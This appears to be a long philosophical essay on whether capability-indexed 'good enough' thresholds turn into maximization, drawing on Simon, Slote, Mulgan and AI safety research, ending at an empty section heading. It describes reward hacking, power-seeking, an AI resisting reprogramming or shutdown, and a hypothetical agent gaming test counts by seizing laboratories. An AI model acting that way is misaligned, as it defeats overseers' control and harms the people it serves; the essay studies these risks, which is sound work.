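# Moral thresholds that rise with an agent's capability, and whether they turn into maximization

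## The argument and the ideas it uses

Satisficing means accepting an option because it is good enough, even when a better one is available. Maximizing means choosing an option that no available option beats. The economist Herbert Simon built a theory of human decisions on satisficing in the 1950s, and the philosopher Michael Slote carried the idea into ethics in 1984. Some AI safety researchers now hope to use it to build machines that stop before they do damage. All of these approaches need a threshold, the value an outcome must reach to count as good enough, which is hard to set for a person with ordinary powers and harder to set for an agent whose powers grow.

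Suppose a charity puts an AI agent in charge of treating a curable disease. The agent can cure at most 100 people a year, and the charity tells it that 60 is enough. Then its capacity grows a thousandfold, to 100,000 people a year. If the charity meant 60 people, the agent may stop while 99,940 people it could have cured stay ill. If the charity meant 60 percent of the people the agent can cure, the agent must cure 60,000. If the charity meant all but 40 of them, the agent must cure 99,960, which is nearly everyone it can. All three readings required 60 cures at the original capacity, so nobody had a reason to ask which one the charity meant.

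Most people will find it hard to accept that the agent may stop at 60, so they will want a standard that rises with capability, meaning the range of outcomes open to an agent and its skill at finding them. But such a standard may rise until "enough" is almost the same as "the best". That may be good when the goal is a cure, depending on what the agent counts as a cure and what it will do to get the last few thousand.

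### Good enough, from Simon to Slote

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized the model of "economic man", who knows every alternative, can work out what each would lead to, and picks the best. He wrote that there was no evidence that people do, or even can, carry out these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler chooser, who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, though both are acceptable, but the seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Choosing this way can also require far less computation. In two chess positions that Simon tried, a sequence of sixteen moves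 allowed about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but finding a clearly winning line, rather than the best one, required examining fewer than 100.

Simon called the threshold the "aspiration level" and thought that it rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he returned to this idea and added that in the long run, choice with adapting aspirations might even be equivalent to optimal choice, once the costs of search are taken into account. He meant this as an aside about people, for whom search takes a lot of effort, but it is an early sign of the problem with rising thresholds. If search takes almost no effort, as it might for a very capable machine, then the best option after allowing for the costs of search is nearly the same as the best option overall. This inference goes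 beyond anything Simon claimed.

Consequentialism is the family of moral views on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. Most consequentialists have been maximizers, who hold that an act is wrong if some other available act would have had better results. Slote proposed that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough. This is more radical than Simon's idea because it allows an agent to settle even when he can see a better option, whereas Simon's house seller settles because he cannot see the better offer.

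Slote's best-known example is a fairy-tale hero to whom the gods grant a wish. The hero asks only that he and his family live in comfort. A larger wish would take no more effort, yet he does not strike most readers as foolish. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka retells a more everyday case of Slote's, about someone who has had a good lunch and could have a free chocolate bar from close by, which she would enjoy. A strict maximizer has to say that she acts wrongly if she leaves it, and Hurka, like Slote, finds that implausible.

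The fairy tale is directly relevant to capability because the hero has the powers of the gods for a moment, and his idea of enough does not change. But the luxury he forgoes is for his own household. If the wish could have ended a plague in the next kingdom, asking for comfort would look much worse. So the example supports a fixed threshold for some goods but leaves open whether a fixed threshold would be adequate for others.

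Hurka also noticed that "good enough" has two senses, and that Slote's writings make claims of both kinds. In the absolute sense, an outcome is good enough if it is above some fixed level of goodness. In the comparative sense, it is good enough if it is reasonably near the best result the agent can achieve. The two often agree. If things are well below the fixed level and the agent could at most raise them somewhat above it, neither sense requires the agent's best. But if the agent cannot reach the fixed level, an absolute threshold requires everything the agent can do, just as maximizing would, while a comparative threshold requires only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. If things are already above the fixed level, an absolute threshold requires nothing more, while a comparative one still requires a reasonable share of the possible improvement.

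As the charity's agent becomes able to cure more people, an absolute threshold becomes laxer relative to what the agent can do, while a comparative threshold requires more and more cures. An absolute threshold of 60 would require an agent who could cure only 50 people to cure all 50, but it is trivial for one who can cure 100,000. A comparative threshold is one kind of capability-indexed threshold, meaning one that depends on what the agent can do. Others depend on the effort an act takes or the sacrifice it requires of the agent.

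### The dangers that "enough" was supposed to avoid

Goodhart's law holds that when people push hard on a measure as a target, it stops tracking what they wanted it to measure. The measure an agent actually uses is a proxy. A charity that cares about health, for example, might count negative test results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the failure develops in language models. Early in training, outputs that score well on the proxy are better. Strong optimization then drives the model toward unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial features determine the score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from law, in which the reward favoured the surface features of expert legal writing and carried no penalty for declining to commit. After training, the model wrote at greater length, with more citations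 and jargon, and avoided giving an answer. The paper also proves that the non-committal policy is optimal under any reward of this type. Summing up earlier work, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure, and that it is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in 2012, and Tarsney (2025) reviews the usual examples in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The most obvious is self-preservation, since a machine that no longer exists can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Another is preserving one's goals. A paperclip maker has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to minimize paperclips, because the change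 would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Resources and information are also useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to cure a disease has as much use for money and laboratories, and as much reason to avoid being shut down, as an agent with a pointless aim.

Most of these means are forms of power, and the fear about power-seeking is that an agent more capable than people would acquire so much of it that people lose control of their future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people who discuss this fear tend to combine. The first is that power would help with many goals. The second, which is stronger, is that agents will actually pursue power. The third, which is much stronger still, is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but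 says he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim. Tarsney is more sympathetic and defends a general tendency toward power. He finds that this tendency often predicts little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, so growth in capability matters. His framework also assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it always picks the plan with the highest average value by its own standards.

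If the trouble comes from agents that push as hard as they can, as that argument assumes, then an agent that stops at a modest threshold may never reach the region where its proxy fails, and has little use for more resources than the threshold requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that neither rationality nor practical pressure forces agents to act as expected utility maximizers, so designers are free to build other kinds, and it gives safety as one reason to do so. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes a design for agents that receive a set of acceptable values, aim to make the expected total fall inside that set, and use performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a related idea to wants that an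 AI system picks up by accident. It compares them to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but hunger is compatible with being a good person wherever food is cheap. The paper proposes keeping such wants satisfied, so that getting around the developers' control is never the best way to satisfy them.

Some writers don't share this hope. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable plan than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder". *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the same site, adds that companies have little reason to make lazy products because customers don't want them. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, even an agent that wants just ten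 paperclips may keep consuming resources forever, because it can always become slightly more certain that it has them. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is another such objection.

If those objections succeed, they apply to a low threshold as much as a high one. The argument about rising thresholds leaves more room for satisficing. Even if an agent with a modest, fixed threshold would be safe, on this argument the safety disappears once the threshold rises in step with the agent's capability.

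### The argument in steps

The argument is a reconstruction from ideas in ethics, decision theory and AI safety. None of the writers above asserts all of it.

1. The standard for good enough conduct rises with ability: the more good an agent can do, the more it must do.
2. A superhuman agent can achieve vastly more than a person can.
3. So the threshold for a superhuman agent comes close to the best outcome available to it.
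4. The dangers of maximizing, Goodhart failure and power-seeking, come from near-optimal pursuit, and an agent need not aim at the exact optimum to run into them.
5. So those dangers return for an agent that satisfices by such a standard.

Step 1 is a moral claim, and a reader can test it by asking whether a more capable agent has a duty to do more, or only finds it easier to do what everyone has a duty to do. Someone who sides with the fairy-tale hero can reject the argument at this step, but then has to address the 99,940 people the charity's agent leaves ill.

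Step 2 needs less defence than it once did. Chess engines have long outplayed every human, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes AI systems that pursue goals independently, including hundreds of agents that took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face in July 2026.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two as they stand, because a threshold can rise forever without getting proportionally closer to the best outcome. Suppose the number of cures the charity's agent can provide grows from 100 to 100,000. Under a 60 percent rule, the number required rises from 60 to 60,000, which still leaves 40,000 undone. Under "all but 40", it rises to 99,960, which is almost the maximum. So the test is to work out what each rule demands as ability grows. This applies to rules that refer to effort or sacrifice as well as those that refer to the best available outcome, since an agent that finds the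 next thousand cures almost effortless can hardly object that they are too much to ask.

Step 4 needs two checks, because Goodhart failure and power-seeking could each occur without the other. The check for Goodhart failure is whether the proxy breaks down below the threshold or only above it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the closest published argument to this step. It argues that errors in specifying and learning a goal are unavoidable, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that continued optimization of capable agents therefore leads through instrumental convergence to a loss of control. It proposes a principled limit on optimization. However, it is about how hard developers optimize AI systems and does not discuss moral thresholds that rise. The check for power-seeking is whether near-best outcomes require much more power than middling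 ones, and whether the agent would act to acquire that power. Thorstad's distinctions apply to whether the agent would act.

Step 5 could also be true even if step 3 is false. An agent that owes 60,000 cures is far below its maximum, but it may need a thousand times the clinics, money and influence it needed for 60. If the danger comes from the scale of what an agent must do, a rule that requires much less than the maximum could still be unsafe. Step 5 can therefore be tested by looking for a rule that requires more of more capable agents, stays short of their maximum, and avoids both dangers. One such rule, if it is also morally acceptable, would refute the argument as a general claim, although particular rules could still fail in the way it describes.

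## Deciding whether more ability should mean a higher standard

The first step of the argument is that the more good an agent can do, the more it must do. The clearest support for it is a story in Mulgan's *The Demands of Consequentialism* (1994). Achilles sits in a locked room with a screen and a keypad. The screen shows how many people live below the poverty line. When he types a number, that many people will rise above the line and the door will open. He sacrifices nothing, however large the number. Achilles types a number well short of the one on the screen and explains that it is good enough for one day. Mulgan calls this justification absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

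Mulgan wrote the story of Achilles to parallel Slote's fairy tale, whose hero makes a wish that does nothing for anyone outside his family. To judge either man, a satisficer has to say what counts as enough good. If it means a large enough total, Achilles has done nothing wrong, because he has lifted a great many people out of poverty. If it means enough for each person he could help, he has failed everyone he left in poverty. But Mulgan points out that the per-person standard would leave ordinary people no time for their own lives, because there is always someone badly off whom they could help.

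That is a serious problem for Slote, who wanted a morality that people could live with. It looks different for an agent with enormous powers. The per-person standard sets an absolute threshold for each person's well-being, so an agent that can help only a hundred people out of a million must help all hundred. An agent that can help all million must bring everyone up to the threshold, but may then leave them comfortable even if it could have made them ecstatic. What an agent owes therefore rises with its ability until it can meet everyone's needs, and then stops rising. Mulgan finds it at least plausible that someone who has met everyone's needs has no further obligations. The Achilles example is therefore good evidence that ability raises what an agent owes while needs remain unmet, but the first step of the argument requires a stronger claim.

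Typing takes Achilles no effort, so his story can't show how ability interacts with effort. Mulgan tells another story for that, about two doctors in an overstretched emergency ward. Steady tires easily, and after treating some of the patients she stops, exhausted. Speedy works longer, treats twice as many, and still feels fresh, but she rests anyway, leaving a few urgent patients untreated. Speedy has done more than Steady, both in total and as a share of what she could have done. Yet Mulgan judges that Steady may rest and Speedy may not. A threshold set at a fixed number of patients, or at a fixed percentage of what a doctor could do, doesn't give that verdict. Mulgan concludes that when people say a doctor has done enough, they mean that she has put in enough effort, so Speedy owes more because she can treat more patients with the same effort.

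Hurka makes a similar point about talent. Suppose Bach or Einstein could reach a fixed threshold of achievement with a small effort. An absolute threshold would then give him no duty to do more, which Hurka finds unacceptable. Setting the threshold high enough to challenge a Bach doesn't help, because it would then never make a difference for most people. Hurka sets aside the loss to the rest of the world and considers only a duty to develop one's talents for their own sake, which he thinks applies to the most gifted at least as much as to anyone else. A comparative threshold does somewhat better, since it would still require Bach to do more, but Hurka prefers the view that people should develop their talents as far as they can.

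If Hurka is right, the standard for achievement and knowledge is the maximum for weak and strong agents alike. But he thinks nobody has a duty to make contented people happier still, so how far a standard should rise with ability may depend on the good in question. An agent relieving pain can stop when the pain is gone, but an agent advancing mathematics has no natural place to stop. The examples of Bach and Einstein are weaker evidence than that of Achilles, because someone who doesn't share Hurka's views about perfection may think that a Bach who stops early wrongs nobody, and it is doubtful that a machine owes anything to its own talents.

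A principle from political philosophy also connects duty with ability: responsibility for remedying a harm should go to agents according to their capacity to remedy it. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post, discusses the philosopher David Miller's argument about this principle. The best swimmer on the beach seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. But Miller worries that "capacity" mixes how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden her. The strongest swimmer may also be fearful, so the rescue would greatly distress her. The post replies that capacity does not include this burden. A person in work clothes can save the child as well as one in a swimsuit, and has as strong an obligation to do so, even though the rescue will ruin her clothes.

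This dispute hardly matters for a highly capable machine, which may be both the most effective helper and the one that sacrifices least. But the principle only identifies who should act. The strongest swimmer's special responsibility for this child doesn't show that she must save more children than other people must. Capacity affects how much an agent owes only when the other helpers can't or won't do everything that is needed.

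### Fair shares

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) argues that the real problem with utilitarianism is that its demands are unfair, not that they are large. As DiGiovanni (2012) explains in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, if everyone who could afford to help the very poor did so, nobody would have to give much. The demands become heavy because most people do nothing and the few who comply have to make up the difference. Murphy argues that an agent owes its fair share, which is what it would owe if everybody did their part, and that this share doesn't grow when others fail to do theirs.

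Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests this view on a standard example in which Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could save one with little sacrifice. John refuses. According to Murphy, Jane must save one child but need not save the other. Horton finds this highly counterintuitive. He accepts that it is unfair to make Jane do John's share, but thinks the strength of her complaint depends on how much the extra work would burden her. When the burden is small, a child's life easily outweighs the complaint. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) adds that the people in need shouldn't suffer for other people's failings either, and that their suffering is much worse than the helper's would be.

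Mulgan also objects that each person's share depends on what would have happened if everyone had complied. If a famine just happens, each rich person owes a share of the relief effort. But if it happened because merchants hoarded grain, or because rich countries ignored the warning signs, then full compliance would have prevented it, and each rich person owes nothing, even though the victims are just as hungry.

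Murphy's fair-share principle, as Mulgan states it, limits how much an agent has to sacrifice, but it requires the agent to choose an action with the best outcome among those within that limit. An agent who can do more good for the same sacrifice must therefore do more good, so the standard still rises with ability, even though the fair-share view seems to be the natural way to resist this. Achilles sacrifices nothing whatever he types, so he must type the full number, even if nobody else is helping the poor. For an agent that sacrifices nothing, Murphy's principle is maximization. Mulgan doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from his statement of the principle.

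A designer could try to avoid this by defining the share in terms of results. Suppose that 100,000 people are ill and that a thousand providers, including the charity's AI agent, could treat them. An equal share is 100 patients. If the other 999 providers do nothing, the agent treats its 100 and leaves 99,900 people ill. This is Jane's case on a much larger scale, and the agent would not have even a small sacrifice as an excuse.

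Hurka objects to comparative thresholds for a related reason. If someone is in intense pain and you could relieve all of it without sacrificing anything, a comparative threshold lets you relieve a reasonable percentage and stop. If many people are in pain, it lets you help only some of them. Hurka finds both results unacceptable, and the charity's 60 percent rule has the same flaw. His objection to this one kind of rising standard doesn't support a lower standard, because he objects that a percentage requires too little of an agent who could easily do everything.

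### What "demanding" means

People usually resist a rising standard because they think it would demand too much. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, distinguishes two versions of this complaint. On the cost-based version, a moral theory is too demanding if following it requires sacrifices beyond some fixed limit, regardless of what is at stake. On the reasons-based version, it is too demanding if it requires greater sacrifices than people have reason to make.

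York argues that only the reasons-based version works. In York's example, villagers take turns keeping watch at night, and a guard who sees attackers must blow a horn, although the sound will draw them to her. She may die, but she can't complain that the rule is too demanding, because on other nights she slept safely while somebody else took the same risk. York thinks the guard would still have to blow the horn if attacks came every few nights, so the duty doesn't depend on attacks being rare, as a defender of a fixed limit might reply. If ordinary morality can sometimes demand this much, a fixed limit on sacrifice threatens ordinary morality as well as utilitarianism.

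The same paper gives an example in which people's power to help grows. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that utilitarianism made only modest demands, because people could do little for strangers. Murphy replied that the demands were modest only because of circumstances that might change, and those circumstances did change. In the past, news of a distant famine took weeks to reach London, and sending food took months. York thinks it would be strange if utilitarianism had been true in Sidgwick's time and had become false as people became able to do more. A moral theory should therefore be judged by what it would require in other possible circumstances as well as the actual ones.

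This applies almost directly to agents with unusual powers. A threshold rule stays the same when the agent's capacity grows a thousandfold, so anyone who adopts it for today's agent should be willing to accept what it would require of a far more capable one. Anyone who had checked the charity's instruction at the larger capacity would have noticed its ambiguity at once. York worries that nobody can survey all possible worlds to find out how demanding a theory is overall. A designer has an easier task, because they only need to check the rule across a range of plausible capacities.

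In York's last example, a nuclear plant is melting down, millions of people may die, and only one worker can find the switch that would save them. York thinks the worker must go in, even at a high risk of death. Few people are ever in that position, but an agent much more capable than everyone else might be in it constantly, if it alone could cure one disease after another.

Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, raises a different problem. Lowering a requirement may not make a theory less demanding. He compares the requirement to a harsh and useless law that is demanding on paper but that nobody needs to worry about, because it isn't enforced. In Case's view, a theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things, whether or not it requires them. Satisficing drops the requirement to do more than enough, but the better act is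 still better, and people may have as much reason to do it as before. Suppose Sally has no duty to buy Susan a present, but can buy her either of two at the same price. If one would give Susan 25 more units of pleasure, a satisficing consequentialist still ranks it higher.

Case's point could matter more for a machine than for a person. People usually stop when they hear they have done enough, but an agent that always does what it has most reason to do would carry on, because permission to stop isn't a reason to stop. If such an agent has a duty to cure 60 people and could cure 100,000, it will cure 100,000. A low threshold for duty restrains it only if something else in its design makes it stop there.

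Ben Bradley, a critic of satisficing, remarks that if a threshold varies with the situation, we need an account of which features set it. Turri, in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, defends satisficing against Mulgan but agrees that its supporters need to spell out their theory in more detail. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, suggests first asking what an outcome is supposed to be good enough *for*. If the answer is minimal decency, the line might fall where the agent has shown enough concern for others to escape blame. Chappell would then look to effort or burden, where burden means what the agent sacrifices by acting, while *When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* uses the ratio of good done to burden.

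The threshold might depend on the agent's capability, the number of people in need, what other agents are doing, or how far anyone can trust the agent's goals. In Mulgan's stories, capability seems to matter mainly because it makes good deeds less burdensome. A third doctor who could treat as many patients as Speedy, but only by ruining her health, would have the same capacity in one sense, yet few people would say that she owes as much. A more defensible version of the argument's first step would be that the more good an agent can do *without extra burden*, the more it must do, as long as people are still in need.

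### Two reasons to let an agent stop

Slote and his critics mostly discuss satisficing as a way to spare the agent sacrifice. The AI safety researchers who have adopted the idea want to use it to limit the harm that a powerful agent with flawed goals could do. None of the writers above compares these motives directly, but as ability grows, the first is a reason to raise the standard and the second is a reason not to.

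A limit on sacrifice, though designed to spare the agent, requires it to help more people as its work gets easier. Suppose nobody has to bear more than 100 units of burden for strangers, and each cure burdens the agent by one unit. The agent owes 100 cures. If it becomes more skilled, so that each cure burdens it by a tenth of a unit, it owes 1,000. If curing people is no burden at all, the agent never reaches the limit and must cure everyone it can.

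Now suppose that the charity wants healthy patients, but its agent has a flawed goal and counts negative test results. With a capacity of 100 patients, it might mislabel a few dozen people before a doctor notices. With a capacity of 100,000 and a matching budget, it might take over the laboratories that run the tests. The same flaw can now do far more damage, and the agent has more ways to raise the count without curing anybody, so the charity has a reason to require a smaller share of what it could do. The charity may even have a reason to ask for fewer than 60 cures, if the agent's new abilities include a harmful shortcut to 60 negative tests. Greater ability might come with a better understanding of what the charity wants, and evidence of that could justify more trust. But evidence of ability alone wouldn't be enough, since an agent can be very good at producing negative tests without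 aiming to make patients healthy.

The two motives also call for different kinds of limit. Sparing the agent calls for a floor, the least it must do, and leaves it free to do more, while limiting harm calls for a ceiling, the most it may do. The agent can respect both limits unless the floor is above the ceiling, as when it owes 60,000 cures but the charity can safely trust it with only 1,000. One solution is to give the charity, rather than the agent, the duty to help the other 59,000. The charity can then work toward meeting that duty by checking the agent's results, raising the ceiling when they hold up, and treating patients by other means in the meantime.

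Achilles never faces this conflict because he knows what the number on the screen means and what the keypad does, and Mulgan asks readers to assume throughout that his characters' probabilities are correct. If the keypad instead raised people's *recorded* incomes by a method Achilles couldn't see, typing the full number straight away would be reckless, and a sensible person would want to try a small number first. The intuition that he must help everyone is still sound, but it depends on a certainty that the designers of AI agents don't have.

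The wish to spare agents from sacrifice may not apply to machines. York notes that even maximizing utilitarianism is undemanding in a world where agents cannot feel happiness or suffering. Case counts an action as burdensome if it requires a significant sacrifice from the agent, is unpleasant, or conflicts with the agent's deeply held projects. A machine with no welfare or projects of its own would not be burdened in this sense by any amount of work.

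In his discussion of Achilles, Chappell considers the weakest possible version of a principle of Peter Singer's, that you ought to prevent something bad whenever you can do so without sacrificing anything. This principle requires little of people, because almost everything they do takes some time or effort. But a machine with nothing to lose would have to prevent every bad thing it could.

Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, make a comparable suggestion about what AI systems ought to believe. People have no duty to believe everything that follows from their existing beliefs, because their minds are too limited. Ma and Valton speculate that AI systems may have greater obligations of this kind because they have more memory and processing power, though they add that current systems also take shortcuts. Their suggestion concerns belief, and applying it to curing people or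 ending poverty takes a further step. But the reasoning is similar, because if a limitation is what excuses people, an agent without that limitation doesn't have the same excuse.

The people who run a machine have to make sacrifices even if the machine has nothing to sacrifice. They pay for its electricity and staff, and they give up other uses of its computers. A charity that would go bankrupt curing the last thousand patients can object that this is too much to ask, although its machine would have no grounds to. If some machines turn out to have welfare, sparing them would matter too, but somebody would first have to work out what burdens them. If a machine has no burdens of its own, any reason to let it stop while people are still in need must come from elsewhere, such as the burdens on other people, their right to decide things for themselves, or doubts about what the machine is really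 pursuing.

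## Setting the threshold by the best available outcome

A comparative threshold depends on how close an agent comes to the best it could do. It doesn't refer to sacrifice, so a designer can apply it to a machine that has nothing to lose. It is also the most direct test of step 3 of the argument, the claim that the threshold for a superhuman agent comes close to the best outcome available to it. Some comparative rules do approach that outcome as ability grows, but others don't, and one of them can even require less of a more powerful agent.

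Let M be the value of the best outcome the agent could bring about, m the value of the worst, and T the threshold. Bradley, the critic of satisficing, states two comparative versions. In one, an outcome is good enough if it falls short of the best by no more than a fixed amount n:

T = M − n

In the other, n is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the permitted shortfall is that fraction of the whole range from worst to best:

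T = M − n(M − m)

People who speak of "90 percent of what it can do" usually have something simpler in mind, a share f of the best outcome:

T = fM

The charity's "all but 40" is a fixed gap, and its "60 percent" is a simple share. If the worst outcome has value zero, the range rule is the same as the simple share, with f equal to 1 − n.

Machine learning researchers also use the fixed gap and the simple share. In *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020) study a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, and can learn an arm's average payoff only by trying it. They want to find every arm that is close enough to the best. In one of their examples, a virologist tests many treatments in the laboratory and sends all the near-best ones on to clinical trials,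 because nobody yet knows which will work in patients. A fixed gap is reasonable there, since it can represent a difference too small for the laboratory test to detect. In ethics, the gap is instead meant to excuse the agent from doing its best.

### What the rules require as ability grows

The table compares a fixed gap of 10 with a 90 percent share. The two rules agree when the best available outcome is 100.

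| Best available outcome (M) | Threshold with a gap of 10 | As a percentage of M | Threshold with a 90 percent share | Permitted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9,990 | 99.9% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,990 | 99.999% | 900,000 | 100,000 |

With a fixed gap, the threshold is 1 − n/M of the best outcome, and this fraction approaches 1 as M grows. A larger gap only delays this. If the gap is 1,000, an agent that can achieve 1,000,000 must achieve 99.9 percent of the best. With a simple share, the fraction is always f. So if "close to the best" refers to proportions, step 3 is true of the fixed gap and false of the simple share.

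If it refers to distance, step 3 is false of both rules. The fixed gap sets the threshold 10 units below the best outcome however capable the agent is, and the simple share sets it further below the best as capability grows. But proportion seems the better reading for this argument, because an agent that may skip 10 cures in a million has to carry out almost every plan that a maximizer would, whereas an agent that may skip 10 in a hundred can leave out a whole clinic.

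To keep the threshold from approaching 100 percent of the best outcome, the permitted shortfall has to grow in proportion to M. A shortfall equal to the square root of M rises from 10 to 1,000 over the range in the table, but the threshold still climbs from 90 percent of the best to 99.9 percent.

The fixed gap also sets very low thresholds for weak agents. If an agent can do at most 10 units of good, a gap of 10 puts its threshold at 0, so it doesn't have to do any good. If it can do at most 5, the threshold is −5, so it may leave things worse than it found them. A gap chosen to suit an agent of middling capability would therefore be too lenient for weak agents and would require strong agents to do nearly the best they can.

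The simple share looks much better for someone who wants to avoid maximization, but it can still require the maximum, or nearly so, in two cases. First, a designer can choose a share of 99.999 percent, which is close to maximizing at every level of ability. Second, the options can be spaced so far apart that only the best one meets the threshold. Suppose the charity's agent could cure 100,000 people with a new drug or 80,000 with the old one, and has no option in between. A 90 percent share sets the threshold at 90,000, so the agent has to choose the new drug even though the threshold is 10,000 below the best outcome.

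The spacing varies widely in the *New Yorker* caption contest data that Mason and colleagues use. Each week people submit thousands of captions for a cartoon, and the public rates them from 1 (unfunny) to 3 (funny). In one contest, 27 captions scored within 20 percent of the best, and in another, 748 did. The same 20 percent rule therefore left the editors with very different amounts of choice, which matters for whether an agent's proxy fails among the options that pass.

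More capable agents usually have more options, so the gaps in value between their best options may be smaller. But a breakthrough that only a very capable agent can achieve might be far better than anything else it can do, and a share rule would then require the breakthrough.

### Why a share needs a meaningful zero

The caption ratings also reveal a weakness in the simple share. In the second contest, a fixed bar of 1.5 admitted only captions within 15 percent of the best, so the best caption must have averaged about 1.76. Half of that is 0.88, which is below the lowest possible rating, so a 50 percent share would accept even a caption that every reader called unfunny.

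Now suppose the magazine relabels its scale to run from 0 to 2. Nobody's opinion has changed, but the best caption now scores 0.76 and the threshold is 0.38, so the caption that everyone disliked scores 0 and fails. In general, adding a constant c to every value lowers the threshold, relative to the options, by (1 − f)c. The percentage therefore has a definite meaning only once the scale's zero point is fixed.

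Negative values cause a worse problem. If the best an agent can do in a disaster is limit the loss to 100, then M is −100 and a 90 percent share gives a threshold of −90. No available outcome is that good, so a rule meant to be more lenient than maximizing makes every option wrong. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) avoids the problem by considering only arms with positive averages. It describes this restriction as rather mild, since the scale can be shifted by a lower bound on the averages where one is known. That may well be true for finding good arms, but for a moral threshold the size of the shift is a substantive decision, because a lower bound of −1,000 gives a more lenient standard than a bound of −100.

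Cures have a natural zero, so the charity can use percentages. A designer who wants an agent to promote overall welfare would first have to decide what level of welfare counts as zero, and people disagree about that. The fixed gap and the range rule don't need a zero, because if every value goes up by c, their thresholds also go up by c and the same options pass.

### When the power to do harm lowers the bar

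The range rule avoids the problem of the zero by measuring from the worst outcome the agent could bring about. But the worst outcome also depends on the agent's powers. Suppose n = 0.1 and an agent can do at most 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. The range is 200, the permitted shortfall is 20, and the threshold is 80. If the agent becomes able to do up to 1,000 units of good or 10,000 units of harm, the range grows to 11,000, the permitted shortfall grows to 1,100, and the threshold falls to −100.

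If zero represents the situation as the agent finds it, the weaker agent must do at least 80 units of good, while the stronger agent may do up to 100 units of harm. The stronger agent can do ten times as much good as the weaker one, but the rule requires less of it because it can also do a hundred times as much harm. This is almost the reverse of step 3.

With n = 0.1, the threshold equals 0.9M + 0.1m, so each extra unit of possible good raises it by 0.9 and each extra unit of possible harm lowers it by 0.1. If possible good and harm stay equal as they grow, the threshold stays at 80 percent of the best outcome's value. It falls below zero once the worst outcome is more than nine times as bad as the best is good. A powerful agent could plausibly face such a range of outcomes. An agent that understands a disease well enough to cure it may also understand how to spread it, and there may be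 far more healthy people to infect than patients to cure.

If the range excludes catastrophes the agent would never choose, the designer needs a way to decide which bad options count, and that decision is close to the one the threshold was supposed to settle.

A better repair is to measure from the current situation, as Hurka's version of comparative satisficing does. If s is the value of the current situation and p is the required percentage of the possible improvement, then T = s + p(M − s). With s = 0 and p = 90 percent, the weaker agent must do 90 units of good and the stronger one 900, however much harm either could do. It is still difficult to say what counts as the current situation. If the agent already runs a country's hospitals, "leaving things as they are" could mean that it keeps running them or that it stops, and s is far lower on the second reading.

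*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on an internship that Jobst Heitzig supervised, describes a learning agent that uses the range rule. In Q-learning, an agent estimates how much total reward each action will eventually bring, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The modified agent instead aims for a value that is a fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. In Bradley's notation, λ is 1 − n. If no action has exactly that value, the agent picks at random between the nearest action above it and the nearest below, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the target.

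This agent treats the level as a target to hit. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* points out that an ordinary satisficer, which only has to do at least that well, can still maximize. But choosing λ turned out to be a poor way to control how well the agent does overall. Its total reward rises linearly with λ when actions affect only the immediate reward, but may not when they also affect what the agent can do next. In one simple example, the agent reaches a rewarding state with probability λ and then collects 20λ there, so its average total is 20λ². A λ of 0.9 produces 16.2, or 81 percent of the maximum, while a λ of 0.5 produces only 25 percent. A boat-racing task seemed to follow a similar curve.

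So "90 percent" in every decision need not mean 90 percent overall, and the relation between the two varies by environment. The report concludes that an agent with λ below 1 will not maximize, but that it might come close enough to try to exploit the reward system. The project's next approach was to specify the total for the whole task and pass the remaining amount from each step to the next. The results were promising in bandit problems but disappointing in more complex settings. The report suggests this is because an ordinary Q-learner only has to rank the best action first, while an agent aiming for a particular level needs numerically accurate estimates.

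### Looking for the best outcome, or not having one

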